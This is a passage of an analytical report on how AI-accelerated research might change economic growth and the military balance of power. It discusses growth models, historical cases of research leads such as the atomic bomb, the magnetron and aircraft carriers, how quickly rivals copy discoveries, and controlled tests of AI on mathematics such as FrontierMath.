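The crops have ranges because each estimate has two versions. Cotton is the exception, since its research productivity rose slightly in one version. Bloom and colleagues give no $\beta$ for medicine because they count new drugs or years of life saved, whereas the equation needs a percentage growth rate.

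### What a tenfold speed-up would take

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, making progress ten times faster initially takes a hundred times as many effective researchers, because the square root of 100 is 10. The field then also uses up its easier ideas ten times faster, so $S$ has to keep growing. To hold a steady pace, $S$ must grow at $\beta/\lambda$ times the growth rate of $A$. Bloom and colleagues assume $\lambda = 1$ in their figures. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, their data for the American economy imply a $\beta$ of about 2. Raising productivity growth from 1.5% to 15% a year would then require a hundredfold increase in research effort, followed by a doubling about every 14 months.

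The low $\beta$ for chips makes chip progress look much easier to speed up than it is. Chip density has grown by about 35% a year, so even a small $\beta$ has reduced research productivity slightly faster than in the economy as a whole. With $\lambda = 1$, tenfold faster progress in chips would need ten times as many researchers at once, and their number would then have to double every year. Estimates for AI research itself vary, and much of the argument about an intelligence explosion depends on them.

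Human researchers could not meet these requirements, but AI systems might if their total cognitive work keeps growing as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. However, $S$ combines scientists, instruments and software into one quantity, and a hundred times as many AI systems with the same laboratory equipment would not produce a hundred times as much research.

The estimates also apply only loosely to weapons, since none of the fields in the table is military. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* doubted that steady percentage growth is the right benchmark. A navy cares whether a sensor can detect a submarine at ten kilometres, not whether the last improvement was 5% or 50%. Bloom and colleagues also mention other possible causes of the decline, such as cuts in basic research or firms turning to defensive research that protects their market position. If these explain part of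 the decline, ideas may not have become harder to find as quickly as the table suggests.

### The share of research that AI speeds up

The rule given earlier for a single project also works for a whole field. Let $s$ now be the share of research time that AI speeds up, and $k$ the factor by which it does so:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $k = 100$, research goes about 4.8 times faster. If a better model raises $k$ to 1,000, the speed-up is still just under 5. Raising $s$ to 0.9 instead, with $k$ still at 100, increases the speed-up to 9.2. A tenfold speed-up, as in the submarine scenario, needs an $s$ of about 0.91.

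The formula assumes that saved time and money cannot help with the remaining steps. Benjamin Jones relaxes this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), where he models a laboratory that spreads a fixed budget over many tasks, some of which machines can do. The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks machines perform, how well they perform them, and how much a shortfall in one task holds back the rest. In the strictest case, his equation reduces to the formula above, with $k$ as the machines' cost advantage over people. In a milder case (his parameter $\theta$ at −1), the same values of 0.8 and 100 give a speed-up of almost 13, because the laboratory moves money from the automated tasks to the remaining ones and uses cheap analysis to get more out of each expensive experiment.

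The difference between 5 and 13 arises because money can buy a second furnace but can't make the first one cool sooner. Benjamin Jones also finds diminishing returns to better AI when the set of automated tasks is fixed. A 1% improvement in machines speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of the research budget, and that share shrinks as the machines improve because their tasks get cheaper.

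### What sets the share in different fields

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, argue that AI is more useful in some fields and stages of work than in others, and that human judgement remains indispensable where data are sparse. In mathematics, where software can check a proof, $s$ can come close to 1, and most of the remaining work is choosing questions and understanding the answers. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, remarks that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He is one of Bloom's co-authors and a different economist from Benjamin Jones.

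Drug development is near the other end. Benjamin Jones lists the steps for a cancer drug: find the mutation that drives the tumour, work out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it without too many side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. AI can already do much of the work on protein structure. But if, say, finding the compound takes four years and testing it takes eight, software that found it instantly would make the whole process only 1.5 times faster. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign such as a shrinking tumour.

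In materials science, the share $s$ depends on which property matters. A laboratory can measure a sample's conductivity in an afternoon, but it may need thousands of hours to learn whether an alloy slowly deforms in a hot turbine. Energy research has the same problem with batteries, which must last through years of charging. Engineers shorten those tests by heating the cells, but heat may age them differently than normal use does. For a new type of reactor, $s$ is smaller still, because engineers have to build one before they can know how it behaves in service.

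Weapons cover almost the whole range, from codebreaking, which resembles mathematics, to missiles, which need flight tests. These are rough judgements, and Benjamin Jones treats the shares as quantities economists still have to measure field by field.

Laboratories can try to raise $s$. Simulation helps most, since it replaces a slow physical step with a fast computed one, but it needs enough data to be trustworthy. Simulation has helped the United States maintain its nuclear warheads without explosive tests since 1992, but the country could draw on the results of more than a thousand earlier tests, and a new kind of weapon would have no such record.

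Running experiments in parallel helps when they don't depend on each other. Testing a thousand alloys that each need a week in a furnace would take 19 years with one furnace but ten weeks with a hundred. But if each result determines what to try next, twenty rounds of experiments take twenty weeks no matter how many furnaces there are.

Robotic laboratories speed up manual work, though by much less than AI speeds up thinking. A robot that works all 168 hours of the week does about four times as much as a technician who works 40 hours at the same pace. In a hypothetical project that is half thinking, 30% bench work and 20% waiting for reactions or tests to finish, AI that does the thinking a hundred times faster would roughly double the project's speed. Adding the robots would make the project about 3.6 times as fast as it was originally. If simulation then replaced half of the physical experiments,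 the project would be about seven times as fast, and most of the remaining time would be spent waiting.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same logic to a whole economy. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest ones, the "weak links", limit the total. The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If $\sigma$ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task leaves output finite. When machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $c$ of all costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

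$$\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with $\sigma$ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output rises by 18% with their preferred $\sigma$ of 0.3, rises by half at 0.5, and more than triples at 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on $\sigma$, which economists know only roughly.

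In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation speeds up research, which produces better machines and more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth speeds up so slowly that it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other main case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then explodes, but not until around 2060, and only because machines take over the last tasks. If people must always do a few per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

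The historical half of the paper is more solid than the forecasts, but it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks each industry had automated and when, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. They label the paper preliminary, and in an earlier draft they projected output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration.

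*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post, accepts the framework but expects automation to come sooner. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model with bottlenecks, by Davidson and colleagues, in which research fields feed into each other and growth can still become explosive if automation advances quickly enough.

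Charles Jones argues that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, which may matter more for the balance of power than any of the growth rates. A builder has to get every link right, but an attacker may need to break only one, for example by hacking a financial system. AI that is excellent at software but mediocre at everything else would add little to a country's output, but the country could use it to do a great deal of damage to a rival.

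### Robots that build robots

Weak links, the tasks that still need people, hold growth back because the supply of people is limited. If robots can do physical work and factories can build more robots, that limit goes away. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) concludes that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if nobody automated research, which is one reason some people think broad automation matters more than automating research.

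Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving has tried to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which he revised in May 2026, he starts from the American government's input-output tables. These record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables give the buildings and machines each industry needs. An economy grows fastest when it reinvests everything it makes. With only one kind of good, that maximum rate would be

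$$g = \frac{1 - a - d}{b},$$

where each dollar of yearly output uses up $a$ dollars of inputs and $d$ dollars of worn-out equipment, and needs $b$ dollars of capital to produce. If, to take invented numbers, half of output goes on inputs, 5% replaces worn-out machines, and each dollar of yearly output needs 60 cents of capital, then $g$ is 75% a year and the economy doubles in 11 months. Binder solves the equivalent problem for all the industries at once. He assumes no new technology beyond the automation of labour.

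He then adds the obstacles one by one. In the table, "around the clock" means factories run day and night, as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Assumptions, added in order | Doubling time, factories used as now | Doubling time, around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
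| Mining and energy become dearer | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Rich economies now take a few decades to double. The doubling time estimated in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) depends surprisingly little on the price of robots. Binder assumes that a \$30,000 robot replaces a \$30-an-hour worker day and night, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. If robots were ten times as expensive and also needed ten times as much computing per worker replaced, the doubling time would still be about a year and a half with robots working around the clock, before accounting for other obstacles. The estimate depends more on the assumption that such a robot can do the work at all. Binder writes that current AI systems are not close to doing everything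 a human worker can, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

Energy is the most serious physical obstacle. Binder estimates that building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Growth would slow from 79% a year with today's fuels to 50% with nuclear power or 45% with solar panels and batteries, which would still be explosive.

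Minerals matter less in the calculation because mining is only about 1% of output. Binder expects copper and nickel to need two or three times as much equipment per tonne as the best ores run out, and he thinks metals together would cut growth by about two percentage points. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* replied that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy. Manufacturers would use less gold as its price rose, but tables of how industry worked in 2017 cannot show how easily they could do so.

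Regulation could stop the process in any one place. Binder argues that the robots would then go to the next state or country, which would collect the profits, and that even an agreement between the United States and China would not bind everyone else. Binder may overestimate how easily the robots could move, because a permissive country also needs the AI, the chips and the machine tools, and a few countries control most of those. Still, the argument gives each government a reason to suspect the others of going ahead.

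Binder and the weak-links economists disagree less than they seem to about what would happen if a few tasks remained that only people can do. Suppose machines take over 95% of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with $\sigma$ at 0.3, output rises once, by a factor of about 3.6, because the formula holds the number of people doing the remaining 5% fixed. Binder moves everyone else into those jobs, so output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short, and by then he expects machines to do the last 5% as well. Much depends on how quickly people can learn the remaining tasks. Office workers whose jobs were automated could probably learn to inspect building sites, but not to grind mirrors for chip-making machines within a year or two.

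Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity supply takes about four years to double and then another two to double again. Later growth could be faster than the table suggests, because factories designed for robots could leave out everything that exists only for human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the effects of such changes and of cheaper, shorter-lived buildings. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought also estimated a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy.

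### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Binder concludes that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in weapons from shells to drones. If output doubles every year, even a two-year head start means four times the production. The early advantage would be smaller, because the first doubling would be slow.

A head start of this kind produces a fixed ratio. Once the follower has automated too, both economies double every year and the leader stays four times ahead of where it would otherwise have been. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers something stronger, a lead that keeps growing. He argues that after AGI, output can pay for more AI and robot labour, which produces more output and better technology, so the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. He illustrates this with the curve

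$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - cY_0t},$$

in which $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $c$ a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world with 40%, and $c$ is such that the leader's curve heads to infinity in year ten. After five years the leader has two-thirds of world output, and after nine years 86%. No real economy can follow the curve to the end, but the leader doesn't need it to.

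The example assumes that the two sides neither trade nor learn from each other. The leader has to start with more than half of world output because the other countries can trade among themselves. If the United States kept its present quarter and the rest traded freely, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the US share above half, and he compares this to Britain, whose share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. A quarter share cannot grow eightfold, so the comparison works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to everyone else's. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

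No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on factories and tools in several countries, and cutting off trade might temporarily reduce every country's output to a third. Davidson replies that an economy that doubles every year or faster soon makes up such a loss, and that the leading country could threaten to cut off trade to get favourable terms. This assumes that fast growth continues without the missing imports. If a country had to reinvent a chip-making machine before it could build more AI, the delay might come when its lead mattered most.

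Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the last century. A leader that sells its AI abroad would also spread the new technology, since most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. German workers might use American AI to build better robots in a German factory, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid sales that are profitable for its own companies. One commenter on the same essay expects leaks to fall sharply once AI systems replace the human staff who know the secrets. That might protect designs inside a datacentre, but rivals could still buy a robot and take it apart.

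Members of a winning bloc might also fear being outgrown next. If 51 of a hundred equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a single strong government could overcome that fear. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. He thinks the United States and its allies are most likely to make such an effort, by extending their export controls on chips to shut out authoritarian states.

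The country that leads in AI may not lead in industrial production. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. They might find it easier to order land cleared and factories built. China also starts with an enormous manufacturing base, which matters more the longer AI depends on existing factories.

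Davidson adds that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected most of the rest would have a far larger economy than anyone else. He also considers whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it owned \$1 trillion of machinery and had nine months before competitors caught up in AI, its machinery would have to double every month to exceed the roughly \$400 trillion that everyone else owns. He thinks this is unlikely, and Binder's yearly doubling would be far too slow.

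Davidson leaves out whether other countries would intervene by force. A nuclear-armed state whose share of world output was falling towards 1% would have years of warning. Its warheads would protect it at first, but a leader with a hundred times its output could eventually outspend it on missile defence, so the smaller state would have the most reason to act before those defences were built.

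## Historical cases: what earlier research leads did to the balance of power

How far one country can pull ahead depends on how long it keeps its discoveries to itself and how well it uses them in the meantime. Five military leads from the twentieth century give some idea of both.

| Discovery or invention | Time to fielding | Length of the lead | What the leader gained | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
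| Nuclear fission, for the atomic bomb (US) | 6½ years | 4 years | Perhaps an earlier end to the war with Japan, then little | Soviet test in 1949 |
| Cavity magnetron, for short-wave radar (Britain) | 1 year on ships, 3 on patrol aircraft | About 2½ years in use | Help in winning the Battle of the Atlantic | German detectors, late 1943 |
| Long-range underwater listening (US) | About 10 years | About 20 years | Knowledge of where Soviet submarines were | Quieter submarines |
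| Guided weapons, for precision strike (US) | Nearly 50 years | 20 to 30 years | Quick victories over regular armies | Slow spread to other states |
| Flying from ships, for the aircraft carrier (Britain) | 8 years | About 10 years | Little | Other navies used carriers better |

### Five leads

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. No other country had an atomic bomb for the next four years, but the United States benefited surprisingly little from its monopoly. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for eleven months. One reason the monopoly brought so little is that in mid-1948 the Americans had about fifty bombs, none assembled, and only around thirty aircraft that could carry them. The monopoly may have stopped Stalin from going further, but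 there is no way to check.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that this sped up the Soviet program by only a year or two, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium. Even so, the first Soviet test in 1949 surprised American analysts, who had thought 1953 was the most likely date.

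In February 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot at the University of Birmingham built a cavity magnetron, which generated powerful radio waves about ten centimetres long. Radar using these waves needed smaller aerials than earlier, longer-wave radar. Small ships and aircraft could use it to detect surfaced submarines, and German warning receivers could not pick up its signals. In May 1943 Germany lost about forty submarines and withdrew most of the others from the North Atlantic. Codebreaking, long-range aircraft and an American torpedo that homed in on the sound of its target contributed to this defeat along with radar. The torpedo probably sank its first submarine that month, and *Six Decades of Guided Munitions* (Watts, 2006) puts its eventual total at 37.

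Germany recovered a magnetron from a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam in February 1943, but its submarines had no suitable radar detector until late that year. In August, its navy suspected that the submarines' own receivers were giving away their positions. Soviet engineers had published a description of a similar device in 1940, but the Soviet Union did not field short-wave radar on anything like the Allied scale.

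The US Navy listened for Soviet submarines using a layer of the sea that can carry sound for hundreds of miles. Sound travels more slowly there than in the water above or below, and sound that strays from the layer bends back towards it. Scientists discovered this channel towards the end of the Second World War. Frederick Hunt of Harvard argued around 1950 that the navy could use it to hear Soviet submarines, according to *The Cold War*, a history on DOSITS, an educational website about underwater sound. A few years later the navy began laying lines of underwater microphones, a network called SOSUS. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000) calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" of American submarine hunting and the following decade one of "Acoustic Parity".

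John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began spying in the late 1960s, helped the Soviet Union learn how well SOSUS worked. The Soviet Union then needed a decade or more to replace its noisy submarines with quiet ones. The American effort kept growing after its advantage had started to shrink. DOSITS dates the network's peak, with 14 listening ships and about 4,000 staff, to the late 1980s. No war tested whether the US Navy could sink the submarines it could hear.

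Guided weapons first proved effective in 1943, when German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with two radio-controlled bombs. Precision strike combines such weapons with sensors that find distant targets and networks that quickly relay their positions. Soviet officers saw its importance early. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, predicted that it would make conventional weapons at least ten times more destructive (quoted in Erickson 2011). But the United States built it, and in 1991 used it to wreck the Iraqi army in six weeks.

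Many observers then expected other states to follow quickly, according to *Precision Strike* from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. They were wrong by about two decades. CSBA's *The Globalization of Precision Strike* quotes Barry Watts's 2013 conclusion that only the United States had been able to use the full combination far from home. The National Interest's *Precision Strike* explains that rivals lacked the money or the need, and that connecting all the parts was very difficult. Russia could not afford much after the Cold War and did not need it in Chechnya or Georgia, while Britain and France chose not to invest.

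Thomas Mahnken's essay *Weapons* (2011) already described the American edge as eroding, and by the 2020s Russia, Ukraine and Iran were hitting distant targets with missiles and drones. While it had that edge, the United States won battles against regular armies but did not defeat insurgents in Iraq or Afghanistan. Daniels and Chang (2021) write in *National Power After AI* that power always depends on context.

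Britain wasted its lead in aircraft carriers. The Royal Navy had the first flat-decked carrier in 1918, but it was also the best in the world at using battleships. Horowitz (2018) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the navy therefore saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned them into mobile airfields that could attack on their own. The Naval Review's *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy* quotes a description of the aeroplane as "an awkward pill for the Navy to swallow", since it was expensive and challenged centuries of traditional thought. For most of the period between the wars, the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft.

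The US Navy learned how to use carriers through exercises. In one in 1929, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a mock raid on the Panama Canal. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) treats the period from then until 1944 as a single learning curve. Some of Britain's choices were reasonable, because it expected to fight in European waters within range of land-based bombers, where carriers were less useful than in the Pacific.

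All five leads are famous because they mattered or conspicuously failed to. Historians rarely write about leads that changed nothing, so the sample can't show how often a research lead shifts power. It also leans towards weapons. Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out in *Engines of Power* that a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, does not mention electricity. Some of the largest effects came from civilian science. The Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, freed Germany from dependence on imported saltpetre for explosives. Pruet and colleagues give it as an example of a discovery that slowly unsettled alliances and power structures.

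### Being first and being able to use it

The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Michael Horowitz have each tried to explain why inventors so often fail to keep the benefits. Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and bring their full benefits only after other technologies change to suit them. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained much more after giving each machine its own motor, which meant replacing the whole system of shafts and belts.

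Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy fastest gains the most power, and that this takes large numbers of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the industries credited with making the United States the leading economy. A reviewer in *Asia Policy* (2025) called his answer "provocative albeit unsatisfying".

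Ding and Dafoe apply the idea to armed forces. They expect general technologies to change military power broadly but slowly, partly by making the whole economy more productive, and to favour states with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Their main evidence is electricity. Practical generators date from the 1870s and 1880s, but electricity's military uses were still multiplying between the world wars. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, yet it could not electrify its forces as Britain did. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. By contrast, they note, Russia was able to keep pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology that depended less on a broad electrical industry. Two countries are a small sample, and Russia also went through a revolution and a civil war in those years.

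In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that adopting an innovation takes both money and the capacity to change recruitment, training and operations. Innovations spread slowly when they require expensive hardware that few states can buy, or when they involve disruptive ideas that threaten the people in charge. According to Daniels and Chang, the US Air Force preferred bombers with crews and accepted intercontinental missiles only under direct pressure from President Eisenhower. Horowitz suspects that similar resistance was behind the American decision not to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

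Organisational capacity is difficult to measure in advance. If the only evidence that a navy could adapt is that it did, the theory explains nothing. Horowitz acknowledges this risk for arguments about military culture. In his study of terrorist groups, he measured a group's flexibility by its age. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of security and diplomatic history, replied that size would be a better measure.

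Of the five cases, carriers fit Horowitz's argument best. Britain invented the carrier and had the shipyards and the money, but still fell behind. Japan, as Daniels and Chang note, had about half the population of the United States in 1938 and a tenth of its output, but it built a navy that could challenge the American one. Organisation seems to have mattered most at the start of the war and industry most by the end. The United States commissioned about a hundred carriers between 1942 and 1945, counting small ones, and Japan fewer than twenty.

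The magnetron fits Ding's theory better, although it was a single component. Britain showed it to the Americans in September 1940 largely because British factories could not make enough radar alone, and American electronics firms then produced it in huge numbers. Precision strike fits both theories. Ding's accounts for the Soviet Union, which understood the idea but had a weak computer industry, and Horowitz's accounts for the United States' allies, which struggled to connect the parts even when they were rich. The atomic bomb was too narrow a technology to test Ding's theory, and its cost explains why so few states followed. Underwater listening also depended partly on geography, which neither theory covers, because the Soviet submarines' routes ran through straits.

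The two disagree most about how fast AI itself will spread. Horowitz thinks that if civilian firms keep driving AI, military uses could spread quickly and narrow the gap between states, while uses developed in secret defence research would give longer-lasting advantages. Ding and Dafoe doubt that laggards inevitably catch up, since buying a general technology is much easier than building an economy around it. Both can be right about research outside AI, because AI is a general technology but what it discovers may be a single sensor or explosive. A country might need the broad base of engineers Ding describes to speed up its science, and then the adaptable armed forces Horowitz describes to benefit from the results.

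### How large a lead can get

Suppose a leader's research suddenly goes $k$ times faster than before, while its rival continues at the old rate but can copy each of the leader's results after $L$ years. After $t$ years, the leader is ahead by

$$\min\big((k-1)\,t,\; kL\big)$$

years of progress at the old rate. At first the rival's own work takes it further than copying would, and the gap grows by $k-1$ each year. Later the rival does better by copying and follows $L$ years behind, so the gap stops growing at $kL$. With $k = 10$ and $L = 2$, the lead grows by nine years of old-rate progress each year and levels off at 20 after about two years and three months. It would be smaller if the rival added discoveries of its own to the ones it copied.

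The rival still gets every discovery only two calendar years late. The 20 years matter when a state relies on something it cannot replace in two years, such as a fleet of missile submarines.

Discoveries also have to reach the armed forces. If the leader takes $F_1$ years to field one and the rival takes $F_2$ years after copying it, the leader has the fielded capability to itself for

$$L + F_2 - F_1$$

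years. With $L = 2$, a leader that needs ten years to field something has no lead at all over a rival that needs eight. This is roughly what happened to the Royal Navy, which needed longer than its rivals to learn what carriers were for. Faster research would not have helped it.

Multiplying the length of past research leads by the speedup from AI gives implausibly large figures, mainly because it assumes that rivals with AI would copy as slowly as the Soviet Union did without it. With a tenfold speedup, for example, the four-year nuclear monopoly would equal 40 years of progress at the old rate, and the 20-year lead in underwater listening would equal 200 years.

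### Copying with AI

If AI also made copying ten times faster, $L$ would fall from two years to about ten weeks, and $kL$ would again equal two years of progress at the old rate. A large lead therefore requires AI to speed up discovery much more than copying.

AI may make imitation faster. Pruet and colleagues distinguish secrets about people, such as what ministers said in a meeting, from secrets about the physical world, which anybody clever enough can work out independently. A capable AI system might rediscover a weapons trick or an algorithm without a spy or a stolen blueprint. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, told them that rapid reverse engineering could weaken patents, which publish an invention in exchange for some years of exclusive use, and make trade secrets more valuable. Companies would then have a reason to publish less, which would slow copying. A rival also cannot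 set out to copy a discovery it does not know about, such as one made inside a datacentre.

A rival might gain more by copying the AI than by copying its discoveries. If the rival stole the leader's system after $M$ years, or somebody released a comparable open model by then, and the rival could then do research just as fast, the gap would stop growing at $(k-1)M$ years of progress at the old rate. With a tenfold speedup ($k = 10$) and a six-month delay, the gap would be four and a half years. Pruet and colleagues noted in February 2026 that only a few countries produced the most advanced models but that many groups were not far behind.

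A state that stole a model would also need computers to run it. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that running a finished algorithm takes far less computing than training it, which would make a stolen model nearly as useful as the original. Some newer models reason at length before answering, and Pruet and colleagues describe tasks that these models can do only with a great deal of computing at the time of use. A state with a tenth of the leader's chips could run fewer copies for less time, so its research would probably speed up less.

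These cases suggest that AI would shorten some parts of $L$ far more than others. The Soviet Union still had to produce uranium after receiving Fuchs's information, and its existing submarines were no quieter after it received Walker's. Suppose a rival needs two years to learn how a weapon works and six to build it. If AI made the learning ten times faster, the total would fall from eight years to a little over six. For a codebreaking method that runs on ordinary computers, almost all of $L$ is learning, so the lead could shrink to weeks.

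None of the five cases involved many fields speeding up at once. The Atlantic in 1943 came closest. German crews faced new radar, a new torpedo and broken codes in the same months, and their navy did not work out which was sinking its U-boats. On a larger scale, Pruet and colleagues think the early Cold War may be the nearest parallel, when a range of powerful new technologies forced governments to rethink security over decades, with several close calls. A state with enough engineers to copy one weapon in four years might need much longer to copy ten, unless its own AI systems could do most of the engineering.

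## Controlled tests of AI on scientific work

The speed-up from AI is an assumption in both the economic models and the historical comparisons, but controlled tests can measure part of it. In these tests, researchers fix the tasks, the budget or the comparison group before they know the results, so failures count as much as successes.

Most news about AI in science comes without these controls. In a 2026 lecture summarised in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out what the attempts cost and how much human experts helped. He also said it can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

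In a biology project from early 2026, GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, helped cut the cost of making a fluorescent protein to \$422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of \$698. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people chose the problem and set the limits of the experiments. The biggest improvement came in a round when the team both gave the model internet access and analysis tools and switched to better starting materials. The result therefore can't show how much of the saving came from GPT-5.

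### Mathematics problems with known answers

In July 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 original research-level mathematics problems. Nearly all are private so that models could not learn the answers in training. A model can reason at length and run code before it submits an answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a program then checks it.

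When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best model solved about 5% of its problems, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% for the company's new model. QbitAI reported that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart.

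The FrontierMath problems changed during those 14 months. Epoch AI had estimated from a sample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of faulty problems at 42% across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43, two of them public.

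Part of the jump from 38% to 98% probably came from repairing the test. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, so probably no model could have come close to 100% on the original set. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 of 48 problems. If all 18 were among the 31 that Epoch left unchanged, the model had already solved about 60% of those. The rest of the jump is still a large improvement, since 98% means 40 of the 41 private problems.

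OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 private problems, along with their solutions. That access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. With so few problems, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Tier 4 checks only the final answer, but mathematicians need proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could write proofs for ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Each problem had a proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, the contributors tried the problems on several leading models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, for up to half an hour each, and none of the models solved any of them.

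The test ran from 28 May to 1 June 2026. It compared OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with three programs that university teams had built around public models. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty mathematicians graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced them. An earlier round in February was open to anyone, and Nature notes that the organisers could not check whether people had helped.

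For seven of the ten problems, at least one system wrote a proof that needed at most minor corrections. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. One proof, about equations with random disturbances, took a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem.

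The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three systems solved one problem by adapting an earlier paper by the person who contributed it, and several solutions borrowed the paper's wording without citing it. Referees found that solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but skipped over the hardest one. It takes an expert to notice such a gap, which makes it harder to replace experts with these systems.

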